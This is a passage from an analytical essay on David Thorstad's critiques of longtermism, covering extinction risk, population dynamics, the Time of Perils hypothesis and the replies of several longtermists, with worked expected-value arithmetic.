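Thorstad changes only the speed of settlement. He supposes that a new colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough for people to want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Settlement then advances at 0.005 times the speed of light, and the long-term project is better only if the risk is below about 0.145 percent per century.

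In this model, the expected value of the settled stars is proportional to the cube of the speed divided by the fourth power of the risk. At a twentieth of the speed, the settled region has one eight-thousandth of the volume at any given time. The required risk is only about nine times lower, because a lower risk also gives settlers far longer to spread.

Thorstad's assumption that every star is worth settling is generous to the case for a large future population. His assumption that settlers wait a thousand years before moving on is less generous than it looks, because the first groups to leave determine how fast settlement spreads, and a few could leave long before their planet was full. The result makes little difference to anyone who expects the risk to fall far below 0.145 percent, but it reverses the conclusion for someone who expects the risk to stay near 1 percent.

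Digital minds, which would run on computers, could change the calculation more than any of this. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates because it is unclear whether they are possible, how likely they are and what their lives would be worth. But he grants that digital populations programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to approach the largest size their resources allow. Someone who cares about creating a huge future population might then put the development and safety of digital minds ahead of the well-being of future humans. Thorstad lets readers decide whether to accept this implication or see it as a reason to doubt the view behind it. His demographic argument applies only to humans, so it is no reason to think that the total number of minds will be small.

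### Smaller catastrophes

Population dynamics also affect which dangers matter most. Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second far worse because it alone prevents all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that this argument assumes the survivors' descendants would eventually make up the loss. Whether they would depends on how people make decisions about having children.

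In the Malthusian model, the population recovers after a disaster. Fewer people means more land and food for each, so families grow until the population is back at its ceiling. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. In a third model, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, fertility depends on wages and wealth. When workers are scarce, wages rise, which makes children easier to afford but also means that parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising them. With the numbers that Alexandrie and Eden use, the long-run loss can be proportionally larger than the original one. If a war destroys half of the capital along with half of the people, wages and wealth per person stay the same, so survivors have no new economic reason to have more children.

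Alexandrie and Eden compare catastrophes by taking the percentage of all present and future lives that a catastrophe eliminates and dividing it by the percentage of present lives it eliminates. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1. A war that kills half the people alive and eliminates half of all present and future lives scores 50/50, which is also 1. If the population recovered enough that only 0.1 percent of all lives were lost, the war would score 0.1/50, or 0.002.

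An equal score means that a dollar spent on preventing the war does as much good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction, provided that governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever danger it goes to. Extinction would still be the greater loss, but under that assumption a dollar cuts the probability of the war by twice as much as the probability of extinction, which makes up for the difference. If governments neglect extinction more than they neglect war, a dollar spent on preventing extinction again does more good.

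Thorstad cites this work to argue that preventing wars and famines may add nearly as many future lives as preventing extinction, to within one or two orders of magnitude. He also suggests that if only 20 to 30 billion people are otherwise still to come, raising that number could be far more important than protecting it, though Geruso and Spears know of no policy that has reliably raised it. Both points count against giving extinction special priority, but they are compatible with caring about the long term, and Alexandrie and Eden grant that most lives lie in the far future. The case for prioritizing extinction is strongest in the Malthusian model. Even there, permanently increasing the supply of natural resources would permanently raise the population, so saving lives might not be the cheapest way to increase the number of future people.

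## Whether uncertainty restores the large numbers

Thorstad's corrections give fixed values to unknown quantities, and the main longtermist reply relies on that uncertainty. We don't know how dangerous later centuries will be, and there is some chance that the danger will become very small and stay that way. The future would then be so long that even a modest chance of this outcome would add more to the expected number of lives than all other possibilities combined.

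### Averaging over different risks

Suppose someone thinks that extinction risk never changes and is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent per century. Humanity can expect four more centuries at the higher risk and 999 at the lower, so the overall expectation is the average of those, about 500 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the low-risk possibility. Averaging the risks first, to about 10 percent, would wrongly give an expectation of only nine centuries.

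Survival is also evidence about the risk. A civilisation that began with those even odds and lasted ten centuries should be about 90 percent confident that it faced the lower risk, because the higher one would probably have ended it by then. Its average estimate of the risk would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent, even though the true risk had not changed. Tarsney points out that uncertainty about a constant risk works like a risk that declines over time.

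This lengthens the expected future, but it does not make every project more valuable. Removing one-hundredth of this century's risk adds 10^8 lives at any constant level of risk, so it adds 10^8 lives however someone divides their confidence between the two levels. A proportional cut is worth more only if risk might be lower later than it is now.

A one-in-a-million chance that risk vanishes after this century, leaving the book's full 5 × 10^16 lives, would double the value of the project that lowers this century's risk from 20 to 19.8 percent. It would add 0.002 × 10^-6 × 5 × 10^16, or another 10^8 lives. A one-in-a-thousand chance would add 10^11 lives, and a 10 percent chance would add 10^13. The simple method gave 10^14, so a 10 percent chance of lasting safety restores five of the six orders of magnitude that the constant-risk model removed.

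This kind of safety requires the remaining risk to be very low. Even a risk of one in five million per century would reduce the estimate of 5 × 10^16 lives by more than a third.

### How long the danger lasts

The Time of Perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, is the usual way of making such safety plausible. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models it as N centuries at a high risk r, followed by a permanently lower one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

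f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V,

where v is the number of lives per century and V is the expected number of lives after the danger passes. The first term can never exceed fv, so any very large value must come from the second. In that term, f × r is the added chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones.

The table applies the formula to the same project, with a 20 percent risk in each dangerous century. The last column extends Thorstad's model to the book's figure by assuming that 5 × 10^16 lives follow the dangerous period.

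| Dangerous centuries | Chance of surviving them | Lives added, later risk 1% | Lives added, later risk 0.1% | Lives added, book's full future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 5 | 33% | 9 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 11% | 4 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^13 |
| 20 | 1% | 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 | 10^12 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 10^8 | 10^8 | 2 × 10^9 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, humanity's position is closer to the second person's, with about a 1 percent chance of surviving.

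That weakens the longtermist reply, but how much depends on what follows the dangerous period. If that period lasts twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent, the project is worth only four times as much as it would be if the danger never ended. If the book's full future follows the twenty centuries instead, the project is still worth 10^12 lives, and the dangerous period would have to last about 63 centuries to bring the second term down to 10^8.

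### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the hypothesis requires risk to fall soon by four or five orders of magnitude and never rise again. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Since technology will presumably become even more powerful, they need to explain why the risk would fall.

One explanation, from the astronomer Carl Sagan and from Ord, is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk, and he tests one version of it, that humanity will become more united. He argues that a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as a country that now has at least 5 percent of the world's population. He says many countries are that large, but only India and China are. Another explanation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in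 which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth.

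Settling other planets would help with natural disasters, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts natural risk at only one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six overall. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI that had already overcome everyone on Earth. Settlements light years apart might be safer, but they would take many millennia to build. If that took fifty centuries at 20 percent risk per century, humanity would have about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting long enough.

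Two further reasons concern advanced AI. Rendall (2024) criticised Thorstad's treatment of space settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, then wrote a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. In the reply, he distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from transitions that humanity goes through once. Superintelligent AI may be impossible and so pose no threat, or humanity may survive its arrival, after which much of the danger could be over. Treating it as a risk that recurs every century therefore exaggerates the chance of extinction. Rendall adds that a benevolent AI powerful enough to have no rivals might also permanently suppress the other dangers.

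Thorstad leaves this last argument largely unanswered, though many longtermists rest most of their hope for lasting safety on AI. In *High risk, low reward* he sets it aside as too complicated for one paper, and he told Pierson and Gibert that the longest written version he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two. He also thinks that forecasts on such subjects contain little information compared with random error and the shared biases of the forecaster's community. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of 10 percent, but it leaves the probability unknown rather than showing that it is as low as one in a million.

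MacAskill himself argues in "Are we living at the hinge of history?" that the present is probably not the most influential time there will ever be. His first reason is that any particular time is extremely unlikely to be the most influential, and the evidence that ours is special isn't strong enough to overcome this. His second is that people's ability to shape events has been growing and will probably continue to grow. He was writing about whether altruists should spend their money now or save it, and everything he argues is compatible with low risk in the future. But his first reason counts against the Time of Perils hypothesis, because the longer the future is, the more surprising it would be for its fate to depend on our century.

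### The longtermists' replies compared

In his comments on Thorstad's forum post, Ord points out that the nautilus lineage has survived for about 500 million years, so extinction risks of around one in a billion per year do occur. If humanity had even a one in 400 chance of lasting that long, he argues, that chance alone would contribute more expected years than the million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. His arithmetic is right (500 million divided by 400 is 1.25 million), but the comparison is weak. The nautilus is a rare survivor among many lineages that died out, and unlike humanity, it has never been able to engineer a pathogen. Its survival shows that a lineage can withstand natural risks for that long, which Thorstad can accept.

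Rendall starts from the economist Nicholas Stern's assumption of a 0.1 percent extinction risk per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which he finds much too low. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Giving equal weight to annual risks of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent raises the chance of surviving ten thousand years to about 18 percent. Rendall also argues that most catastrophes, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, and he puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why he didn't choose 0.5 or 50 percent, he replied that it was "just my subjective judgement", though he was fairly confident that 0.5 percent was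 too low.

In a comment on Rendall's essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected more generally that academic critics of longtermism, including Thorstad, give too little attention to model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model or parameter values are right. He prefers Tarsney's paper because it considers a range of possible risks. This is partly unfair to Thorstad, who acknowledges in *Three mistakes* that the population projections could be wrong and invites readers to apply their own views. But each of his revised totals assumes a single level of risk or a single path for fertility, and Chappell is right that an expected value should average over the possibilities.

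The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the most explicit numbers, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025). If there is a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, avoids all the others until risk falls that low, then preventing the catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what it would be if it guaranteed safety. A 1 percent chance that humanity creates as many people as possible divides the value by another hundred. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these reductions hardly matter, because one estimate of the future's size is 10^52 lives. They matter more for the book, whose figure is much smaller. For the project that cuts risk from 20 to 19.8 percent, they reduce 10^14 lives to 10^10, which is still a hundred times the project's value at constant risk. The second reduction is also larger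 than the book needs, since MacAskill assumes a stable population, not a maximal one.

MacAskill appears not to have published a direct reply to Thorstad. The closest he has come is a passage he wrote with Greaves before *Three mistakes* appeared, which Pierson and Gibert read out to Thorstad. In it, Greaves and MacAskill argue briefly from model uncertainty that, without known scientific obstacles, it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will never settle space or create digital minds. Replies to Thorstad's paper have come mainly in forum and blog posts, which he says he doesn't answer because he thinks researchers should conduct such debates in journals.

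### Shedding zeros

Thorstad has a general answer, which he calls "shedding zeros". He told Pierson and Gibert that whenever he presents his work, someone asks whether they could accept his point and remain a longtermist, since they might lose eight orders of magnitude to his argument about population, or nine to his argument about the Time of Perils, and still have enough left. He agrees that this reply works against any one objection, but says longtermists cannot keep repeating it. In October 2025 he told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that in his planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, he will combine many modest objections instead of looking for a single fatal flaw.

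Reductions of eight and nine orders of magnitude would together cut the book's estimate of 5 × 10^16 lives to half a life, but would still leave 10^19 of the 10^36 lives estimated for the Milky Way. MacAskill's relatively cautious figure is therefore more vulnerable to this strategy than the enormous ones he and Greaves have used elsewhere. But the longtermists who replied to Thorstad think the reduction should be much smaller, and his own corrections can't simply be multiplied together.

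A constant extinction risk of 20 percent per century cuts the book's figure to 40 billion lives, and permanently low fertility cuts it to between 20 and 30 billion. Each correction removes about six orders of magnitude, but their effects overlap, because a quickly shrinking population would have few people in later centuries even without extinction. If the corrections were independent, together they would leave only about 20,000 future people. With American fertility, the rough sum over generations came to 17 billion future lives, and adding the 20 percent risk lowers it by just over a quarter, to about 12.5 billion.

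A future of 5 × 10^16 lives, however, requires both lasting safety and a population that stops shrinking, and the chances of these multiply if they are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the joint chance is 1 percent and the large future contributes 5 × 10^14 expected lives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it contributes only 50,000. It contributes more than the 12.5 billion lives of the small future when the joint chance is above about one in four million, or one in two thousand for each. The two may also be positively correlated, which would raise the joint chance, since a civilisation able to end extinction risk might find ways to make raising children easier.

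So to keep the expected number of lives small, Thorstad must be more than 99.99997 percent confident that these two things won't both happen. His evidence, a few decades of fertility records and a lack of good arguments for the Time of Perils, doesn't justify that much confidence. He thinks the whole disagreement is about priors, meaning how likely one considers a claim before looking at the evidence. He finds the Time of Perils "crazy" while his opponents find it plausible, and he says both sides agree there is little evidence to settle the matter.

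### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Even if lasting safety is fairly likely, the chance that one donation makes the difference may be tiny. Tarsney cautiously supposes that spending a million dollars raises the probability of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14, or one in fifty trillion. In one version of his model, humanity stays in the solar system for at most 500 million years, the same period as in the book's larger figure. The million dollars would then do twenty times as much good as spending it on a short-term cause if there were no risk after the first thousand years, but only 4 percent as much if the later risk were one in a million per year.

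On these assumptions, someone who thinks the later risk will be either zero or high must put the probability of zero at 5 percent or more, the lower end of Rendall's estimate, for the long-term project to win. On more generous assumptions, where the money buys a one in ten billion chance and the civilisation it protects is a hundred times as valuable as today's, the project wins even at an annual risk of almost 2 percent. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on what a donation can achieve as on how long humanity might last.

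Longtermism wins overwhelmingly once Tarsney allows for space settlement. He gives what he regards as minimum probabilities to four hopeful assumptions:

- one in a thousand that humanity settles the stars;
- one in a thousand that the annual risk is then at most one in a million;
- one in a hundred that settlers travel at 80 percent of the speed of light or faster;
- one in a million that they use the energy of each star to support vast numbers of minds.

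Together these make the long-term project at least fourteen billion times as good as the short-term one, but most of its value then comes from extremely unlikely outcomes.

Tarsney calls such choices "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to bet on God. He suggests measuring how Pascalian a choice is by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, in equal amounts of probability, until the recommendation changes. On some reasonable views, ignoring only about 10^-18 of probability at each end would be enough to favor the short-term project. On more optimistic views, it would take 10^-8 or more. He doesn't know at what point, if any, people should stop trusting expected value. Elsewhere he defends a weaker rule, under which people must usually follow expected value when the probabilities are moderate but may often ignore chances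 smaller than about one in a billion.

This worry applies more to individual donors than to governments. If lasting safety has a 10 percent chance, a project large enough to cut extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points has a one in 5,000 chance of securing the enormous future. Governments routinely act on chances of that size. Tarsney's million-dollar donor has at most a one in fifty trillion chance, even if lasting safety were certain.

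Ord wrote in his comments that the longtermists' estimates could be roughly right as expected values, but that much of that value comes from very unlikely outcomes, and people might have reason to be suspicious of expected value in such cases. He suggested that this might make a better critique than Thorstad's. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he shares some of these worries but knows of no alternative theory of choice that he likes, and he has not pressed the objection in print.
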